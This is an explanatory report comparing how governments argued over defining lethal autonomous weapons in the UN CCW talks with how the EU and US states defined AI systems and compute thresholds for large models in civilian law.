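# Defining Autonomous Weapons and Defining AI in Civilian Law: How the Disputes Compare

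## What does a legal definition decide, and how can it be narrowed?

A legal definition sets the meaning of a term in a law or treaty, and so determines which things and people the text applies to. Governments at the United Nations have argued since 2014 over the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), the talks' term for a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Campaigners and newspapers call these weapons "killer robots". In civilian law, the European Union and several US states have argued over which software counts as an AI system, and over which of the largest AI models need separate rules. The two disputes hardly overlap in law. The version of the EU's AI Act that member governments agreed in December 2022 excluded military, defence and national-security purposes, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial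 intelligence act*, a summary of the law's passage.

### Scope and obligation

Scope is the set of systems, models or parties that a rule covers. An obligation is what the rule requires or forbids them to do. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a rule regulates, whom it regulates, and where and from when it applies. Most disputes in both fields are about what and whom a rule regulates.

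The *Rolling text* (2025), a working paper of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, separates scope from obligation. Part I describes the weapon. Part III contains the prohibitions, including a ban on using an autonomous weapon when the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require.

A party that expects regulation has good reason to care more about a law's definitions than its prohibitions. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of AI definitions, that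 if the model also falls into the Act's "systemic risk" class, the provider must notify the European Commission, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's security. A company that gets the threshold for that class moved above its own model avoids all these extra duties at once. Fighting them one by one would require winning several arguments, and a later amendment could still add a new duty. Adams and colleagues warn that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach.

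Conversely, a party can accept a wide definition when the obligations are light. The rolling text affirms that the laws of war already govern every weapon, whatever its technology, so a clause that merely repeats those laws adds little to a government's obligations even if all its weapons are in scope. Loosening obligations is easily confused with narrowing, which means any change to a definition or threshold that leaves fewer systems or parties in scope. After the experts' last session, in September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for a text that no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. Those cuts loosen obligations but take no weapon out of the definition. In The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous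 weapons talks in Geneva*, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that also wants a treaty, complained that the definition itself appeared weaker. Only that complaint concerns narrowing.

### Function, technique and number

One of the three main ways drafters set a law's scope is with a functional definition, which describes what a system does. In the weapons talks, a system counts as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention, whatever it looks like. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that the system need not use AI.

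A technique list defines a system by how engineers built it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered software developed with any of the methods listed in an annex, if it also produced outputs such as predictions or decisions. A numerical threshold uses a measured quantity. The final AI Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Other thresholds use training cost or a company's annual revenue.

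How a definition can be narrowed depends on its form. Functional definitions usually join their conditions with "and", so adding a condition can only shrink the set of things covered. If a weapon had to identify, select and engage a target and also learn in the field, the definition would exclude every weapon that follows fixed rules. A technique list joins its items with "or", so deleting an item narrows it. Raising the number narrows a threshold. An exemption can narrow any of these definitions. For example, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market.

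A numerical threshold leaves little room for argument, but it can go out of date within a few years. Lists of outputs also become outdated. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, noted that an influential international definition covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably left out software that generates pictures and text. The EU's drafters had to add "content" to their list.

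### Too much and too little

As Schuett uses the terms, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover.

Missile defence is the standard military example of over-inclusion. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts missile-defence and sentry systems among existing weapons that can detect and engage targets autonomously, and notes that weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions have existed for decades. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles therefore meets a definition based only on function. If the rule aims to stop machines from choosing which people to kill, the definition covers the gun unintentionally.

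The civilian example is a task force that New York City's council set up in 2017 to examine the city's use of automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the working definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. O'Shaughnessy recounts that by the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its aim from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones deserved oversight. The EU's 2021 proposal drew the same objection from AI specialists at Germany's Deggendorf Institute of Technology, who complained in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) that it would classify "almost all existing and future software" as AI.

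Under-inclusion gets less attention than over-inclusion, perhaps because it imposes no compliance costs. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, British regulators used an algorithm to set school grades. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistics, but it raised the same worries about bias as far more complex systems, and senior officials resigned over it. A law that covered only modern machine learning would not have applied to it. Similarly, a weapons rule that covered only AI would miss weapons that can pick their targets from pre-set parameters without it.

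O'Shaughnessy advises starting with a broad definition and narrowing it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm comes solely from complex algorithms. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a narrower definition, but it does not reveal their motive. A company trying to shield its model from regulation and a scholar worried that the law would cover spreadsheets can propose the same amendment with the same justification.

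### Training compute

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, is a convenient measure for the largest AI models. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. People often confuse the two, as Adams and colleagues' handbook does in its entry on the AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 such chips a full week. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which a 2023 US executive order used for reporting duties, would take ten times as many.

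Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but capability is hard to measure in advance, so they count the operations used in training. Research on scaling laws has found that prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute increases, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms.

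Training compute is a crude proxy, as its defenders admit. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the fine-tuning involved usually added only about 1 percent to the training cost. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) therefore propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests to decide what precautions a developer takes. Direct estimates of risk would be better in principle, but they are not yet reliable.

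Adams and colleagues worry that a compute threshold may encourage developers to build models just under it. Heim and Koessler's answer is that a developer who cuts compute generally ends up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. This answer becomes less convincing as methods improve, because a model under the threshold can then match one that was over it a year or two earlier.

### Where the arguments take place

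The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict arms that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties. The main treaty contains general provisions, and separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, and *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes this as the absence of any formal objection. A state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, but a single objection can block it, and some governments now speak of a de facto veto. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing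 themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

EU laws pass through three institutions. The European Commission drafts a proposal. The Parliament, elected by voters, and the Council, made up of national governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Council can pass such a law by a qualified majority, so no single government can veto it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023, and the Parliament adopted it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

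In a US state, the legislature passes a bill by majority vote and the governor signs or vetoes it. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Since then, California has enacted a successor, SB 53, and New York its RAISE Act.

In the CCW, the governments that own the weapons write the rule, and each can refuse it. AI companies, by contrast, have no vote on laws made in Brussels or Sacramento and must persuade someone who does.

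### The claim under test

The claim is that parties facing regulation push the line upward so that their own systems fall below it.

Raising a training compute threshold, for example from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, narrows a legal definition of AI models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold rise in the threshold amounts to about twenty months of growth. Under a fixed threshold, more developers cross the line every year, including less wealthy ones, and Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to consider raising it. They also give a reason to lower it, since better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with less compute. A company that asks for a higher threshold may sincerely believe it is only keeping the law aimed at the same few firms, but the change would still narrow the definition because fewer models would be in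 scope than under the old threshold.

Weapons have no such unit. Raising the threshold for them means requiring more autonomy before a weapon counts. A ranking might put a landmine lowest, then a missile-defence gun, then a loitering munition that circles an area until its sensors find a target, and finally a machine that rewrites its own mission. A government that already fields the first three would gain from a definition that only the last could meet. The ranking is rough because nobody approves a mine's explosion at the moment it happens, so if the only test is whether a human intervenes, a mine is as autonomous as anything above it. Machines higher in the ranking have to work out more for themselves, but governments can disagree about how much, and they have no number to settle it.

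It would count against the claim if a regulated party asked for a wider definition, or if people with no system near the definition's boundary successfully pushed for a narrower one.

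## How did states argue over what counts as an autonomous weapon?

Several governments had their own definitions of an autonomous weapon before the UN talks had a common text. They wrote these definitions for different purposes, and two existing weapons show how much they differed. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has an automatic mode in which it detects incoming missiles and fires at them without an order. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, detects enemy radar and dives into the transmitter.

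### Five definitions and two weapons

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Phalanx | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Covered | Covered |
| UK military doctrine (2017) | It understands higher-level intent and can choose its own course of action | Left out | Left out |
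| China's working paper (2018) | It has five characteristics, among them that nobody can stop it and that it learns | Left out | Left out |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | It selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Covered | Covered |
| Stop Killer Robots | It detects a target and applies force to it on the basis of sensor input, without a direct human command | Covered | Covered |

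The US Department of Defense uses its directive to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials before they are developed and fielded. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person. The department waives the extra approval for weapons that an operator supervises and that fire at equipment to protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attack, so the directive's wide scope puts little burden on the Phalanx, which the navy has used since 1980. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as an anti-tank missile that homes in on the tank its crew chose. The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons became one of the last points of dispute in Geneva.

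British doctrine from 2017 defined autonomous systems much more narrowly. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent and direction, and to decide between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The Phalanx and the Harpy did not qualify, because the Phalanx cannot understand its captain's intentions and the Harpy follows a fixed search rule. This definition allowed the Ministry of Defence to state that Britain possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee on AI complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The ministry's 2022 policy on military AI referred instead to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. By 2026 British diplomats in Geneva were arguing for some of the broader wordings under discussion.

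China's paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of an autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human control through the whole task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills or maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, extending its abilities beyond what people expect. The Phalanx falls outside this definition because its crew can switch it off, and the Harpy does because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. The requirement that a weapon kill regardless of target narrows the definition most. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would prohibit almost nothing that is now lawful. In 2022 China used the same list to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons a rule would prohibit, rather than all the weapons it would cover, and allowed that states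 might use others under human control.

Arab48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026) summarises the definition used by the ICRC, which promotes the laws of war. The user only switches the system on, and sensors and software then compare what they detect with set characteristics of a target. That describes both example weapons. Within this wide scope, the ICRC has since 2021 asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on the rest. A navy could keep the Phalanx under those rules. Stop Killer Robots uses a similar definition, and in September 2025 it urged governments to keep a broad description as the scope of any agreement (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

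Some experts distinguish the Phalanx from the Harpy. The Arms Control Association's 2016 article *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* classes the Phalanx as automatic rather than autonomous because it stays on its ship, fires at objects and repeats preprogrammed actions in a fairly controlled setting. The Harpy also follows a programme, but it flies over open territory where its user cannot know what it will encounter. On this view the setting matters as much as the software. That is sensible but hard to write into a treaty, because a gun that counts as "automatic" at sea could also be used near an airport, where the sky is crowded.

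In a 2022 article, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared twelve official definitions from states and from bodies such as the ICRC and NATO. The definitions variously stressed the weapon's autonomy, its ability to adapt, the control that humans keep over it, and its purpose. Taddeo and Blanchard argued that these differences hinder agreement on rules, because governments that start from different aspects arrive at different legal and ethical problems. Their own definition covers weapons that can identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention. Any one of the three is enough, so it is wider than a definition that requires all of them. They also treated lethal autonomous weapons, which direct force at people, as a subset of autonomous weapons. Diplomats in Geneva spent two years debating the same three verbs and the word "lethal".

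### The chair's draft, 2024 to 2025

The parties to the CCW had asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. At the group's second session of 2024, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed working from a rolling text, a single draft that changed as the talks went on. Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, wrote after that session that the group could hardly be further from a meaningful outcome. The draft opened with a characterisation, the talks' word for a working description of LAWS that does not claim to be a final legal definition. Its wording changed quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a disarmament group's archive, lists a revision of the characterisation on 3 September 2025 and further suggestions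 the next day.

Much of the dispute was over the word "lethal." Its opponents argued that death is an effect of using a weapon, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. But the word was in the group's mandate, and several governments refused to drop it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that the chair kept "lethal" and defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person. A weapon with that capacity would stay in scope even when somebody used it only to damage objects or cause injury, but a weapon that could not kill anyone would be out of scope. The GGE on LAWS's version dated 18 December 2025 dropped the definition but kept "lethal" in the weapon's name, along with the point about non-lethal use.

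The verb "identify" also disappeared from the chair's drafts but returned beside "select" and "engage" in the December text, which applies all three to "functionally integrated" weapons and technological components. Because a system must do all three, restoring "identify" narrows the definition, at least on paper. Suppose an intelligence unit identifies twenty vehicles as hostile, and a munition then chooses which of them to hit. The munition selects and engages, but its makers could argue that people did the identifying. In practice, much depends on how lawyers interpret the word. If matching a vehicle to a stored description counts as identifying it, the added verb would exclude few sensor-guided weapons.

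Three clauses followed the main sentence in December:

- Clause A keeps a system in scope even if a human operator has set the parameters of the target.
- Clause B keeps it in scope even if someone can use it without causing loss of life.
- Clause C leaves the description open to later change, including the exclusion of certain types of system.

Clause A matters most for weapons like the Harpy. Its user decides beforehand which kinds of radar signal it should attack, so without the clause a government could argue that a human had chosen the target. A government could argue the same about the Phalanx, because people set the speeds and flight paths that mark an object as a threat. Clause B keeps a weapon in scope even if somebody fires it only at equipment. Clause C could narrow the scope, because it lets any government that dislikes the result seek an exemption for, say, missile defence. The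 draft also came with a warning that no part of it had consensus until all of it did. In January 2026 the chair explained the changes to observers in an online consultation. Acheson (2026) used the words "cautious optimism and remaining concerns" in the title of a report on the consultation in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

### When a human has picked the target

By the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the characterisation had become paragraph 25 of a draft report. Clause A had gained a second sentence, which excluded a system when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. The exclusion narrowed the December text and closely resembles the boundary of the US directive's semi-autonomous category. There was a sound reason for it, since few people think a missile is autonomous merely because it steers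 itself to the ship that a sailor aimed it at.

The difficulty was how far the exclusion reached. Ireland called it a loophole, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that Monday afternoon, which was produced by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. The longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable its user's original judgement about the target becomes. For example, an enemy command post that an officer picked at noon may hold a family by evening. Brazil had proposed that the user should also have to determine when and in what circumstances the attack would happen, and Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand were among the states that welcomed this.

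The chair offered a shorter version that added "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. This would have widened the characterisation, because fewer weapons would have met both conditions for exclusion. Israel recognised this and objected, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of Tuesday's meeting. It argued that the critical judgement is who determines the target, and that a human has already made it by the time the weapon strikes. Belgium, which wanted a broad text, also opposed the addition, fearing that it would exclude weapons once a human had fixed both the target and the circumstances. But those weapons would have been excluded without the addition, since fixing the target was already enough.

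China's delegate objected that armies have used weapons set off by their targets since the First World War, and that nobody can know beforehand exactly when such weapons will engage. China argued that if the exclusion required people to determine that moment, the characterisation would cover many non-autonomous weapons. It proposed saying that the moment "may" count, depending on the operational context, or deleting the phrase. The United States preferred "the timing of attack", which Japan supported as concise and understandable. Britain proposed "the circumstances of engagement", which Canada, Denmark and South Africa accepted. Singapore replied that no commander can determine circumstances, because weather changes and enemies react, so people could only take the anticipated circumstances into account. South Korea agreed.

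These alternatives would have had very different effects. Requiring that the time of an attack be fixed is a demanding condition, which a munition circling for hours would often fail. A requirement to take anticipated circumstances into account would have kept few extra weapons in scope, because competent staff officers already do this before any attack.

The words "specific group of targets" raised a separate problem, because a group can be anything from one convoy to an entire army. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama backed an ICRC suggestion to write "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had determined each member. Norway said it understood the chair's wording to exclude a system from the definition if the operator has chosen an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or the column of tanks on a particular road. The definition would still cover a system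 if the operator has named three fighters in different parts of the battlefield, or has sent it after a general trait such as being an enemy vehicle. Norway's reading makes the exclusion fairly small, but the phrase itself leaves governments free to read it differently.

Whether the Harpy counts as a LAWS depends on the mission. It does if a unit launches it to search a region for any enemy radar, but it probably does not if the unit sends the Harpy against one radar station that the unit has already located. The Phalanx is easier to classify as a LAWS, because a crew that turns on automatic mode and waits has not yet picked any target.

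### "With lethal force"

In the final week, governments that valued the word "lethal" tried again to include it, proposing to say that the system engages a target "with lethal force". South Korea presented this as a limited fix that respected the existing compromise, since clause B, now paragraph 25b, would not change. Israel and Greece supported the proposal. Japan also supported it, on the understanding that it would not limit the scope to weapons whose use causes death, and Germany could accept it if 25b was kept.

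Belgium answered that the phrase added a criterion and could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, which have no inherent capacity to kill. Its delegate recalled that accepting "lethal" in the characterisation had been a major concession. Panama pointed out that the laws of war also protect civilians against injury and protect civilian property, so a rule about killing alone would cover less than those laws do. Switzerland suggested "with force", which Norway, Canada and Belgium could accept. Denmark also preferred it but promised not to block consensus over lethal force. New Zealand said a compromise text should make clear that "lethal" described a capability, and that any particular use might only injure or destroy.

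States also argued over whether the definition should say that the system "can" identify, select and engage targets, or that it operates "to" do so. Israel preferred "to" because it linked the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. Britain wanted "can", and Norway, Canada and Belgium agreed. The choice was between defining a weapon by its capability and defining it by its purpose. A weapon that can choose targets but usually waits for orders would meet the "can" definition, but its owner might claim that it does not operate "to" choose them. Ireland rejected a third proposed wording, "designed to", as another loophole.

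If the characterisation covered only weapons designed to apply lethal force, states could argue that it excluded some weapons already in service, which a test of capability would include because they can kill. The Phalanx can kill people, but engineers designed it to destroy missiles. The Harpy's warhead would kill a radar crew, but the manufacturer sells it as a weapon against radars.

### The final night

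On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised report and asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25 yet, because its wording might still change. Most speakers were ready to accept the rest, some with regret. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Switzerland called the text a minimum basis and warned against diluting it further, and Brazil said much the same.

The chair explained paragraph 25 in a formal session on Friday evening, to put the explanation on record before the group adopted the text. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, "including the manner of engagement". The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function. The chair also asked governments to read the paragraph's opening and 25b, which concerns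 a system's effects, as a single package. The reference to the manner of engagement suggests that a phrase about force had stayed in the paragraph. If so, the chair's reading limits the phrase's effect roughly as New Zealand had asked.

The chair then explained that, in the exclusion, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they only name a category or class, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still a LAWS. This reading is close to Norway's, and it keeps the exclusion from cancelling the clause about target parameters. The chair's explanation left out timing and circumstances, so it did not answer Ireland's worry about judgements that go out of date. The explanation is part of the meeting record, and a government that later wants a looser reading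 can treat it as one chair's opinion.

No other delegation spoke about paragraph 25 at that point. Turkey put on record the understandings it had prepared for the moment of adoption. It would join the consensus on the basis that the characterisation was descriptive and left future understandings open, as 25c provided. It read the passages on human judgement and control as creating no standard beyond the existing laws of war, and as not requiring constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. It took the word "must" in the report to restate obligations that each state already had. In its view, a ban on systems changing their own mission would not prevent autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a human had already authorised. Turkey added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. These understandings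 did not change which weapons the characterisation covered, but they reduced the consequences that being covered might have.

The chair proposed stopping the clock and sent the delegates to another room to finish. They adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though it is officially dated the 4th. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was still unpublished when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday.

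Other governments responded the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference where the parties would decide what to do with the report. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it, but repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. China and Britain welcomed the consensus and called for a new mandate within the CCW. None of the three reopened debate on the characterisation. The United States had been more active over the wording during the session, proposing to replace "functionally integrated" and to change "a human" to "a human being". Like Russia, it opposed binding rules, and according to Arab48 it pressed for more flexibility on the role of humans in decisions.

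Austria was the most openly dissatisfied. Its delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

Stop Killer Robots said that both the definition and the measures to reduce harm to civilians were weakened in the final hours. The timing of the changes only partly supports this. The exclusion for chosen targets was in the draft before the session opened. By Thursday morning, the chair had also removed a paragraph that the December text had worded as a duty not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

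Other provisions were lost in the last day and a half. On Thursday Armenia praised the revised draft for keeping safeguards on reliability, but the adopted version no longer mentions them. Human Rights Watch reports that explainability and traceability are missing too. The organisation also objects that the report requires compliance only with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The chair described the standard slightly differently, as international law applicable in armed conflict, which could include some human rights law.

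The complaint about the definition is plausible but harder to confirm. The chair kept paragraph 25 open longest, and a phrase about lethal force would have been a late addition that campaigners had reason to dislike. But the group rejected a test of purpose or primary function, which would have exempted far more existing weapons, including the Phalanx. The resulting characterisation is narrower than the December draft in one clear respect, the exclusion for chosen targets, and much wider than Britain's 2017 definition or China's 2018 one. Paragraph 25c still allows states to exclude whole types of weapon later, and they have two more years of talks in which to ask for this.

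## Why did the EU narrow its definition of an AI system?

The European Commission proposed a very broad definition of an AI system in 2021. National governments narrowed it because they feared it would cover ordinary software, including programs that their own police forces and public offices relied on. Parliament preferred an international definition. The final text follows its wording but adds the governments' main exclusion, so a program that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI.

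Two real systems, both described in Kayser-Bril's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, a November 2021 article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, show the effect of each change. Austria's employment agency, the AMS, gave unemployed people an "employability score" and used it to decide who could get training. The score weighted a dozen facts about a person, such as gender, age and nationality. The weights came from a statistical regression, which finds the weights that best fit past records, though to a job-seeker the score would have looked like a fixed points system. AlgorithmWatch reported that it discriminated against women. France's benefits agency, CNAF, calculates payments with old computer code that applies human-made rules. AlgorithmWatch found that the system could create debts that claimants did not owe.

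The entries for October 2021 follow the Commission's own explanation, and the others apply the wording of each version to the two systems.

| Version | Operative words | Austrian score | French payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Software "developed with one or more of the techniques" in an annex | In | Probably in |
| Commission's explanation, October 2021 | AI is when "a mathematical or algorithmic specification is intractable" | In | Out |
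| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Determines how to achieve objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling" | Disputed | Probably out |
| Council, December 2022 | "Infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" with listed methods | Probably in | Out |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | In | Probably in |
| Final Article 3(1), 2024 | "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Probably in | Out |
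| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Leave out "basic data processing" and simple prediction | In doubt | Out |

### From the annex to "learning, reasoning or modelling"

The 2021 annex had three groups of techniques, which Boone (2023) reproduces in full in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*. The first was machine learning. The second was logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that specialists supply. The third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. The Deggendorf specialists complained about the third group because almost any program uses some of these methods. The Commission could also add similar techniques to the annex without going through the full legislative process.

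The Commission soon began to read the definition more narrowly. That summer its staff told operators of public-sector systems that expert systems were not AI, although the annex named them. In October a press officer gave AlgorithmWatch the "intractable" test, which roughly means that nobody could write out the solution as explicit rules. The press officer would not give a final opinion on the Austrian score but said it fell under the definition because a regression, not a person, had set the weights. By that reasoning, the French code fell outside the definition.

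Governments wanted the change in the law itself. At least ten of those that sent written comments that autumn called the definition too broad or asked to restrict it. The Council's consolidated table of comments (2021) includes these:

- Estonia wanted to cover only the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning.
- Denmark objected that the text took in common statistical systems that had been around for decades, and proposed requiring "a level of autonomy".
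- Slovakia asked for one practical example of a true AI system that used only the third group of techniques.
- Sweden said the definition would seriously affect its police, because it covered simple systems with unchanging algorithms determined by humans.
- Belgium also mentioned police search tools, and pointed out that randomised medical trials use statistical approaches.

In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland warned of a disproportionate burden on ordinary automated processes. Austria complained that the annex would classify almost any modern software code as AI. Austria's employment agency had built a system near the boundary of the definition, though the comment doesn't connect the two. Sweden and Belgium were more explicit about their self-interest, naming tools that their own officials would have to make comply.

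Slovenia chaired the Council's work in the second half of 2021. Its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), gave two reasons for a new definition: to provide legal clarity and to exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI. Under the new definition, an AI system had to work out how to achieve its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Kayser-Bril, who had seen a draft, reported that the Act would cover only systems that learn, which would exclude even the Austrian score. The Council of the EU's compromise text of 29 November is wider, since it also covers systems that use reasoning or modelling. A regression is a statistical model, so the Austrian agency could not have been sure that its score was excluded.

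According to a summary on JD Supra, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The position dropped the annex, required "elements of autonomy" and limited AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A recital, which explains a law without imposing duties, excluded systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons". This is the clearest exclusion of the French payment code. The position was less strict about statistics than it appeared. Trincado Castán (2024) points out in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that other recitals listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search methods as examples of the two remaining approaches. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether somebody will find work.

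### Parliament and the OECD

In a 2022 draft opinion, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee proposed a definition that left out logic-based systems, making it even narrower than the Council's. In March 2023, Parliament's political groups instead agreed on wording close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's 2019 definition covered a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The United States had already put almost the same words into a 2020 law. Parliament said it wanted legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance.

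Commentators disagreed about whether this narrowed the definition. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* called it the narrower option, closer to what conservative groups wanted than to the broad definition favoured on the left. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, considered it broad. Each description fits part of the text. Parliament required some autonomy, which the Commission's definition had not, but it also removed the list of techniques, so no method was exempt. The French code calculates payments by itself and could easily have met the autonomy requirement. A recital still mentioned learning, reasoning or modelling, but the article required none of them.

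On 8 November 2023, a month before the negotiators reached a deal, the OECD revised its definition. A system now had to infer from its input how to generate outputs, the list of outputs included content, and objectives could be "explicit or implicit". Boone notes that each of these changes matched something in an earlier EU draft. The EU then adopted the revised wording almost unchanged in Article 3(1). The final definition also includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but "may" makes this optional, so a model that never changes after release can still qualify.

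The definition separates AI from other software by its ability to infer. Recital 12 explains inference partly as the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which is how the Austrian agency obtained its weights. The recital also keeps the Council's exclusion for rules defined only by people. Parliament therefore got the form of definition it wanted, while the governments kept the exclusion they cared about most.

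### What the guidelines leave out

The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The guidelines exclude databases that sort or filter records, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, and forecasts that just repeat an average, such as predicting that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's mean. They also exclude some machine learning, such as models that speed up weather simulations by approximating how clouds behave.

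One passage makes it doubtful that the definition covers the Austrian score. It excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", on the grounds that they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Long-established use is a sign that a system belongs in this group. The exclusion could cover only software that makes such calculations faster, or it could cover the regression models themselves. On the second reading, the Austrian score is excluded because it is a regression model, which is the same reason it was included four years earlier.

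The first reading is more convincing. The passage's examples concern technical computing, such as dividing bandwidth between satellite users, and none involves assessing a person. Elsewhere the guidelines treat a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions as AI, and the Austrian agency obtained its weights from past records in much the same way. Still, an agency that wanted to keep its scoring tool out of scope could cite the sentence about regression.

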